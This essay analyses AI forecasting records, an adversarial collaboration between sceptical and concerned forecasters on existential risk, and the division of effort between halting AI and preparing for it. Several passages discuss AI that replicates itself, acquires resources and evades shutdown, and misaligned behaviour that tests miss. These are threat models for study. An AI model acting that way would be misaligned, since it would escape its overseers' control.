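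The overall figure depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they did not want to dominate the result. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. On METR's time horizon, the pace is 1.04 against the central path of Lifland and Kokotajlo's model and 0.66 against a line they had mistakenly drawn on a graph. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research is low mostly because they lowered their estimate of the starting speed-up, as they explained in a reply on Second Thoughts.

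Kokotajlo and colleagues also graded their own predictions, though they published every numerical prediction and result in a spreadsheet. Their scenario depicted AGI arriving in 2027, which they considered the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They should therefore have expected progress to be slower than in the scenario more often than faster.

A larger group of worried forecasters did not overestimate the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

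| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
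| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. It was far too low on revenue and about three times too high on public concern. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421 entrants, had earlier greatly underestimated how fast AI training would become more efficient. Her model of when AI would transform the world assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30 percent each year. The actual figure was about 200 percent, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a reader quoted under the *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* post. Her forecast depended heavily on the 30 percent figure, which came mainly from one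 paper about an easy task. Several smaller errors in the model also made her forecast too cautious.

### Sceptics and accelerationists

People who doubt that AI will soon change everything have made fewer forecasts that can be scored. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of a list of tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, rates that forecast as correct. It rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. It rates Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months as false, at least in the sense that matters. Brundage warned that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would arrive that year, which the collection rates as likely false.

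The collection warns that people who make notable predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot to happen. Marcus also had the same advantage as the "no change" rule in the tournament, because most dramatic things do not happen by a near deadline. His success is some evidence that the enthusiasts expected change too soon, but it doesn't show much about whether he can tell when something dramatic will happen.

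AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) selects the twelve public predictions it calls the loudest. Five had been settled by August. The forecast of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad came true, and the other four failed: Amodei's about code, Musk's, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

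Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, measured how late forecasts came true. Unlike a pass-or-fail grade, this distinguishes a forecast that comes true six months late from one that never does. Over an 18-month period, he found that what the leaders of AI companies promised within six months generally took between six and 18 months. By this standard, they were only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts fell in between. Todd included himself among those who had expected progress to be slower.

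Neither list includes a graded forecast by Marc Andreessen, David Sacks or Jensen Huang, the most prominent accelerationists. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI, have made more specific forecasts. Matthew Barnett does not expect the American economy to grow by more than 15 percent in any year up to 2029, and Ege Erdil gives a 30 percent chance that AI will fully automate remote work within ten years. It is too early to judge either forecast, or the claim by the "AI as normal technology" school that large economic effects will take decades.

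### Whether a mixture would have done better

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred and the expert panel predicted slower progress, which might suggest that an average of the two would have been about right. Their forecasts of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, are almost directly comparable. A central path from the *AI 2027* model has AI completing coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, while the panel's experts expected 3.4 hours. The true figure will probably fall between the two, which would make the first forecast too high and the second too low.

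Even here, the combined forecast depends heavily on the method of averaging. The arithmetic mean of 120 and 3.4 hours is about 62 hours, while the geometric mean, which suits quantities that grow by doubling, is about 20. The forecasters also had different information, because the path comes from an April 2025 model and the panel answered a year later, when another year of results was available.

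Most of the other forecasts are even harder to compare. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median year for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The panel's median of 2050 is for AI that beats professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because these are different events, averaging 2029 and 2050 would not give a forecast of either one.

Worried forecasters tended to make similar mistakes on similar questions. Both *AI 2027* and the median of the 421 overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue, though *AI 2027* underestimated revenue only slightly. Adding more worried forecasters would not have corrected the SWE-bench error, but adding a typical panel expert might have. On revenue, someone even more bullish would have helped more, so the best person to add to an average depends on the question.

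People also disagree about which measure of progress counts. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tests overstate what AI does in real work, which is messier than a test a computer can mark. He cites data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle with 80 percent success in OpenAI's work grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. If real work is the right measure, the panel was less wrong than the test results suggest, and *AI 2027* was further off. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published any in comparable detail.

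That same autumn, METR published a report from inside Anthropic, and several forecasters moved the other way. The AI Futures Project had already brought its dates slightly forward in August (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026), and now brought them forward again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought the direction was right but worried that some people were overreacting. He complained that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier.

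Panels have mostly predicted too little progress on tests of AI ability, and *AI 2027* predicted somewhat too much. Someone who gave both some weight would have avoided the largest errors of each, but this is suggestive evidence at best for combining the camps' forecasts. Nobody has run a proper test, which would put identical questions to every camp on the same day and score all the answers by the same rule.

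### From next year to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to use the tournament records to decide whom to believe about extinction. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

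The short-range questions could hardly have separated the camps by accuracy. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and people who give similar answers get similar scores, even if they disagree about 2100. Many of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may be of little use in judging whether an AI would act against its developers.

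Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events much less far ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The year 2100 is about 27,000 days away. Their skill may extend that far, but no one has been able to check.

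A record of forecasting the speed of AI progress also covers only one part of the risk. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. The panel already puts the first of these at 80 percent for AGI. Raising it to 100 percent, with the second unchanged, would increase the probability of catastrophe by only a quarter. Forecasters whose probabilities of catastrophe differ a hundredfold must therefore disagree mostly about the second part, on which tests of mathematics and coding have little bearing. Faster progress could raise the second part as well, by leaving less time for safety work, but the camps dispute how much.

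Nobody has scored forecasts of the second part in the same way. One reader of the *AI 2027* grading pointed out that forecasts of benchmarks and revenue can be graded exactly, while claims about whether a model is aligned are almost impossible to grade until something goes badly wrong. Another year without a catastrophe also barely counts against someone who puts the risk by 2100 at 20 percent and spreads it evenly, because that implies a chance of only about 0.3 percent in any one year.

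People who forecast technical progress well may not forecast politics well, and much of the dispute about strategy depends on political questions. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which foresaw chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. The propaganda he expected AI to produce did not appear, and American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that Kokotajlo's technical claims held up and that most of his political and cultural ones did not. Nardo thinks the same is true of the safety community in general, and that politics and economics will increasingly decide how AI turns out. If so, having foreseen the progress of language models gives a researcher's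 forecast of whether China would keep to a treaty little extra credibility.

The forecasting records are more useful for shorter-range decisions. They give good reason to expect that AI will pass next year's tests sooner than the median expert thinks, and governments have good reason to prepare rules earlier than the panel's dates suggest. The records also give some reason to trust AI experts over superforecasters on the speed of progress, though the superforecasters have since caught up.

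The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

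## What happens when the camps argue and write together

Forecasting records can't yet show which camp is right about extinction, but the camps can compare their reasons. If each side has evidence that the other lacks, a long exchange should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised two such exchanges, and neither narrowed the gap much.

The first was the 2022 tournament. After four months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group had persuaded the other much. Some readers doubted that this was a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before, and that they had discussed it alongside a dozen other questions.

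### Eight weeks on one question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a smaller, more intensive follow-up from April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The 22 participants spent eight weeks examining whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

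Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10 percent.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with a member of the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes together.

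By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Little of even this small convergence came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent while their median rose, so whether they became more worried depends on which average one uses.

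Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the gap. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned group attributed nearly the same arguments to them. The sceptics knew that the concerned group worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless. Most people in both groups also said they were satisfied with the other group. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding. "Moderate" seems right, since a person can summarise an argument correctly without seeing why others find it convincing.

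### How a crux is scored

A second possible explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, their views about 2100 would move closer together once they saw what happened. The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes. They chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour.

For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. Those two numbers and their overall estimate of catastrophe determine the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. Suppose Alice puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and sees a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent. If it doesn't, she must lower it to 15.7 percent, because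 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20.

The first score, the value of information, is the amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now and will average 0.2128 once she knows the answer. The question is therefore worth 0.0045, or about 2 percent of what she would gain from a crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe happens. That may sound poor, but it is about as good as the concerned group's highest-ranked questions.

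An event that would greatly change people's minds can still score badly if they think it very unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave such deaths only about a 0.2 percent chance. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent also cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of raising it to 1 percent, because the average of their possible future estimates must equal their present one.

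The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how far an answer would bring two people together. The question that did best asked whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For one typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
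|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the discovery a 15 percent chance and Yael 31.5 percent, which the organisers combined into 22 percent. Weighting the gaps with and without the discovery by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, by how much each person's forecasting score would improve if they adopted the other's view and the other was right. On that scale, the question closes 5.35 percent of the gap.

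The groups would converge mainly because the testers probably won't find these abilities, which would make the concerned participants less worried. If the testers do find them, Blake and Yael will be further apart than they are now. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake and raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, while the concerned group's median would stay at about 25 percent. The concerned group's figure would then be 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times, but the gap in percentage points would hardly change.

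Some popular topics of debate were poor cruxes. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate if the American economy grew by 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the US government made companies test AI systems before release. The groups did disagree sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070, with a median probability of 43 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent among the sceptics. But agreeing about growth might not have settled their disagreement about the danger, because ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely and four saw no effect.

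Among the questions with answers by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would have ignored a change of mind by the alignment researchers, while the concerned group gave some weight to one by the superforecasters. Participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence rather than planning to copy their peers. Still, if each camp waits for its own experts to react, evidence that persuades one camp's experts may have little effect on the other camp.

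### The evidence on dangerous capabilities so far

In 2023 participants estimated the chance that, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that the most advanced models can devise effective ways to replicate on their own, gather resources effectively and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent.

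The break-in at Hugging Face makes the sceptics' 1 percent look too low. However, breaking into a company does not by itself show that an AI can keep copies of itself running, pay for them and resist attempts to shut them down. The jump in METR's time horizon in May 2026 makes these abilities more plausible, since surviving outside a laboratory would take many steps, but it doesn't demonstrate them.

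The wording is also open to dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong found several of the criteria confusing and thought one was much harder than the rest, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers if the model needs specialised hardware. One sceptic in the study had the opposite worry, that a model might only barely meet all three conditions. Some concerned participants would find a positive answer reassuring, because it would mean that testers had caught the danger in time.

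A negative answer in 2030 may also reassure people less than participants expected. The concerned group expected to worry less if years of progress passed without visible signs of these abilities. But if a model can behave badly in ways that tests miss, the absence of signs is weaker evidence that the abilities don't exist. Nobody has asked the same participants to repeat their 2023 forecasts, so it is unclear how recent events have changed their views.

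### A longer period and a wider range of harms

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10, with AI as the cause in each case. The median forecasts for at least one of them were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
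|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40 percent rather than 30 because medians from separate questions need not add up.

Rosenberg and colleagues take these results as substantial evidence that the groups differ about timing, but the wider range of outcomes matters too. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms, it was less than five times theirs before 2100 and 1.3 times over the thousand years. Measured as a ratio, most of the gap closes when the set of harms is widened. In percentage points, widening it increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and only the longer horizon reduces the gap, to 10. Many sceptics thought advanced AI could do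 great damage but would be unlikely to kill nearly everyone this century.

The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88 percent. But their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. They attributed the delay to important tasks that would still need people, slower progress in robotics, and the time companies and societies take to adopt new technology. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent.

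### Slow change and long arguments

These forecasts rested on different ideas about what normally happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something much more intelligent.

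The camps also broke the future into steps differently. Many sceptics listed what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, while some concerned participants listed what must go right for humanity to survive. With five independent steps at 50 percent each, the first method gives about a 3 percent chance of extinction and the second about a 3 percent chance of survival. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is over which outcome will happen if nobody does anything special.

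A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned group's position, they left out the first item on that group's own list, the claim that survival requires many things to go right. Misunderstanding may therefore have played a slightly larger part in the disagreement than the survey suggests, and on a very important point.

The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Another reader questioned whether this is a general difference in worldview, since nobody knows whether the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects. They may only have needed long arguments because they were predicting something without precedent. That seems plausible, but it doesn't make the arguments more reliable. One commenter replied that long arguments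 about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. That failure would be stronger evidence if the superforecasters had earned their records on questions about distant, unprecedented events.

### What 22 people can show

Eleven people on each side are too few for precise rankings of cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that only a few rankings held up when they allowed for chance. Recruitment for the concerned group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, so the group may represent that foundation's circle better than the whole safety community. Its members' initial estimates ranged from 4 to 65 percent, and nobody as certain as Eliezer Yudkowsky took part. The study also did not compare halt advocates with lab safety researchers.

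The study also can't show whether the two groups disagreed because of what they knew or how they reasoned, since everyone in the concerned group was a specialist and nearly all the sceptics were generalists. A fairer comparison would include more sceptical AI researchers and more worried superforecasters.

Nobody has found a way to pay people for an accurate forecast about 2100. The organisers paid for hours worked, and participants could not expect a reward for being right about extinction, but they did have reasons to keep their old views. A forum commenter argued that these reasons were stronger on the concerned side, because people who believe they are preventing the end of the world have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do. Superforecasters also have reputations tied to a method, but the commenter is probably right that they would lose less by moving from 0.1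 to 2 percent.

These weaknesses make the exact numbers unreliable, but they don't account for the lack of convergence, which also appeared in the larger tournament. The result fits what happens in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some of this last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory holds, which is useful even if nobody switches sides.

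### Rivals who write one text

Unlike people who exchange forecasts, people who write a text together have to find statements they can all endorse. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) did this across one of the widest divides in the field in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written the essay behind the normal technology school, and their co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027*.

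The project came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants searched for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until each was satisfied that it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the result, which lists eleven points of agreement.

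Several points concern "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. The writers agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They still disagreed on the main question, which is whether it will arrive that soon. At the time, the three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it any time soon, and thought that building it would require slow feedback from the real world.

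Other points of agreement are weaker, because people with very different forecasts can agree that something is possible. All five writers thought it possible that AI would match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also said they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still failed at simple jobs such as booking a flight. However, Kapoor and Narayanan thought benchmark results show little about how easily AI can replace workers, while the other three considered some benchmarks important evidence that AI will soon automate its own research.

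On policy, the writers agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that whistleblowers and outside researchers need better legal protection. They wanted governments to build their own expertise and watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

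They disagreed about why these measures matter most. All five regarded alignment as unsolved and expected tests to miss some misaligned behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that other kinds of control would help manage the risk, while the *AI 2027* writers expected those controls to fail against AI far more capable than people. A guide in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* discusses why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and how difficult it is to understand one worldview when committed to another. The joint article avoided this difficulty by looking for actions that make sense under both views.

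The International AI Safety Report 2026 has to accommodate the views of many more people. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that advises the writers. The panel can object to a passage, but the writers have the final say. Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion instead of forcing a compromise. For example, it says that expert views differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI.

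This way of drafting keeps minority views visible, which an agreed average would not. However, readers can't tell whether a view attributed to "some experts" belongs to three people or eighty. Separate, anonymous forecasts from the contributors would show how common each view is, and whether people who agree on the wording assign very different probabilities.

### Agreement on tests and rules

The two sides of the joint article planned to keep working together on measurements that could show early which side's expected future is coming. This is probably the most useful thing opponents can do when argument alone doesn't change their minds, because a measurement that both sides accept in advance is harder to explain away later. The crux study suggests that each side must also think the result uncertain, agree on what would count as a positive answer, and say how far it would change its mind.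 The question about 15 percent growth failed the last condition because participants could not agree whether such growth would be good or bad news.

Opponents can also agree on rules without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that AI kills 60 percent of humanity. That may well be true for independent audits or whistleblower protection, because the burden they impose is small compared with either danger. It is much less convincing for a worldwide halt, which would require far greater sacrifices that are harder to justify if the danger is small. Asking only for what everyone accepts would give governments a sensible minimum, but halt advocates and lab safety researchers would remain as divided as before over whether anyone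 should build superintelligence.

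## Dividing effort among rival approaches

The camps can act without first agreeing on a strategy, and they may do better if they never all adopt the same one. A community that is unsure how to prevent a catastrophe can spread its people over several approaches, just as investors who have a favourite company usually buy shares in others too. This argument for pluralism holds even if everybody has the same beliefs, because it doesn't depend on averaging opinions.

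### Ten chemists and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays and rule out structures that don't fit the pictures, or guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have revealed it.

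Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group did not. Extra people on one method usually add less and less, and at some point the next person would do more good on the other method. Kitcher describes this with a return function, the chance that a method delivers the answer if n people work on it. One form he considers is

p(n) = P(1 − e^(−kn)),

where P is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people.

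Suppose there are ten chemists, only one of the methods can succeed, and k is 0.3 for both. P is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. If all ten use X-rays, their chance of finding the structure is 0.57. If six use X-rays and four build models, the two chances are 0.50 and 0.21, which add up to 0.71. No other split does better. To find the best split among N people, Kitcher looks for the point where one more person would add the same to either method, which gives

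n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂)/2k

people on the better method, or 6.2 in this case. Splitting the group pays when there are many people, when the methods respond quickly to extra work, or when their prospects are fairly close.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and geology benefited from their work when the theory turned out to be right.

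The argument supports variety in what people work on, not variety in what they believe. All ten chemists can think X-rays are the better method while four of them build models. Kitcher doubts that people would often do this unprompted, because someone who wants to believe true things has little reason to work on a theory that is probably false, unless they see themselves as part of a team.

Disagreement can divide effort in the same way even when researchers aren't trying to cooperate. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that scientists often differ about which method is best and so spread out across methods. The AI safety factions have done roughly this. If the long exchanges between worried and sceptical forecasters had converted one side, the community would have gained a shared view but might have lost some of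 its protection against that view being wrong.

### Ambition as a way to spread people out

Kitcher also argues that ambition could lead a community to a good split with nobody assigning the jobs. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all ten chemists on X-rays, each has a 5.7 percent chance of the prize, while one who left to build models would have a 7.8 percent chance. Once two have left, each of the ten has a 6.8 percent chance, and nobody gains by moving. An X-ray chemist who switched would drop to 5.9 percent, and a model-builder who went back would drop to 6.2 percent. The group's chance of success is then 68 percent, a little below the best possible but far above the 57 percent it would have if all ten selflessly chose the better method.

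Ambition is less effective at spreading people across methods when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose five people are enough to give a method its full chance of success, but one person alone achieves only a tenth of it. An even split would give the group a 90 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if everyone uses X-rays. But one person who switched from X-rays to the other method would have a 3 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 6 percent, so nobody switches. If four people switched together, each would have a 6.7 percent chance. Kitcher concludes that science is more flexible when a laboratory director can take a whole team along.

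The model is very idealised. Viola cites Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg's list of its assumptions: scientists respond rationally to incentives, the projects are fixed in advance, and everyone knows who is working on what and how likely each project is to succeed. Network models such as Kevin Zollman's drop the assumption that everyone knows what the others are doing. Viola also describes Michael Strevens's work on herding. When nobody can measure a project's success for years, scientists depend on their colleagues' opinion of it to keep their funding, so too many of them join popular projects.

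AI safety seems prone to herding for this reason, since it may take decades to learn which approach was right. The prize also works better for technical research than for politics. A researcher who finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model will become famous, but if a treaty prevents a catastrophe, nobody will be able to prove it did.

Funders can correct for herding or make it worse. Viola points to the Human Brain Project, a large European attempt to simulate the brain on computers. In 2014 nearly 800 scientists signed a letter to the European Commission because they feared the project would crowd out other kinds of neuroscience. AI safety is closer to having a central planner than most sciences are, because most of its charitable money comes from one foundation. A funder in that position could deliberately support approaches it considers less promising. To do that well, it would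 have to compare how much the next grant would add to each approach, not just how promising each approach is overall.

### When one approach harms another

Kitcher's model-builders do nothing to hinder the chemists who use X-rays. Suppose instead that each model-builder uses up scarce samples of the molecule, which cuts the X-ray team's chance by a fixed share of its value. The group's chance of success is then:

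| On X-rays / on models | No harm | 5% per model-builder | 10% per model-builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

At 10 percent, the previous best split does worse than putting everyone on X-rays. The best split is now nine on X-rays and one on models, which is only about one percentage point better than no split. Above roughly 12 percent, nobody should build models. Splitting effort therefore helps only if the approaches don't undermine each other much.

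With harm of 10 percent, chemists who chase the prize end up split seven and three, and the group's chance of success is 0.55, lower than if they had never spread out. This is because people who switch to model-building consider their own chance of the prize but ignore the damage to the colleagues they leave.

### A halt and a race as complements

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, the 2025 reply to Tegmark, treats the factions' strategies as a hedge and argues that seeking an international halt is compatible with preparing for the race to continue. Someone who trusts in preparation can still think a halt is safer, and supporters of a halt can be glad that others are preparing in case it fails. Even if a halt is extremely unlikely, that is no reason to oppose one, and a safety researcher can support it publicly without changing jobs.

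Unlike Kitcher's methods, the two efforts may help each other. The halt described in the post is temporary, so people would still need alignment research to build superintelligence safely afterwards. One commenter pursues both aims, expects to get less of each than the world needs, and hopes that the two together will be enough. This hope is reasonable because even a partial slowdown would give researchers more time.

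Other commenters thought the plans do conflict. One argued that people who work only on preparation signal to the public that the danger is manageable. Companies that want to race can then point to these experts and ask why they aren't calling for a halt. Another wrote that anyone who isn't trying to stop the race has a reason to want their own side to go faster. Halt advocates can add that fear of a careless rival helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic. People who prepare by joining a company that competes at the frontier are also part of what a halt would have to stop.

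Lab safety researchers can reply that little would change if one responsible developer stopped. If Anthropic closed, its American and Chinese rivals would carry on, and a treaty would be about as hard to negotiate as it is now. If that is right, work at such a lab barely reduces the chance of a halt, and the community can support both approaches.

The reply is convincing for one researcher but less so for a whole company, because every developer can make the same argument and the race is made up of those developers. The reply is also hard to reconcile with another claim lab researchers make, that a frontier company's safeguards put pressure on its rivals to follow. If a company can influence its rivals that much by example, it might also influence them by stopping. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's call for a slower pace within days of it, though endorsing a slowdown is much easier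 than stopping.

The harm probably also depends on how people prepare. A university researcher who studies deception in AI and signs statements supporting a moratorium does very little to reduce the chance of a halt, but a company employee who speeds up the next model and tells legislators that everything is under control could reduce it a lot. One commenter suggested that people can work on alignment and still give money to those trying to stop the race. This could reduce the conflict while preserving most of the community's hedge.

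For people who put more hope in preparation, suppose preparation has the chances of the X-ray method, a halt has those of model-building, and each person who prepares cuts the halt's chance by 10 percent. Six and four is again the best split, but it raises the chance of success only from 0.570 to 0.585. With nine people preparing and one advocating a halt, the chance would be 0.567, slightly lower than with all ten preparing, because the nine would almost cancel the advocate's work. These numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated the real ones, but whichever plan someone prefers, the value of hedging depends heavily on how much the plans interfere with each other.

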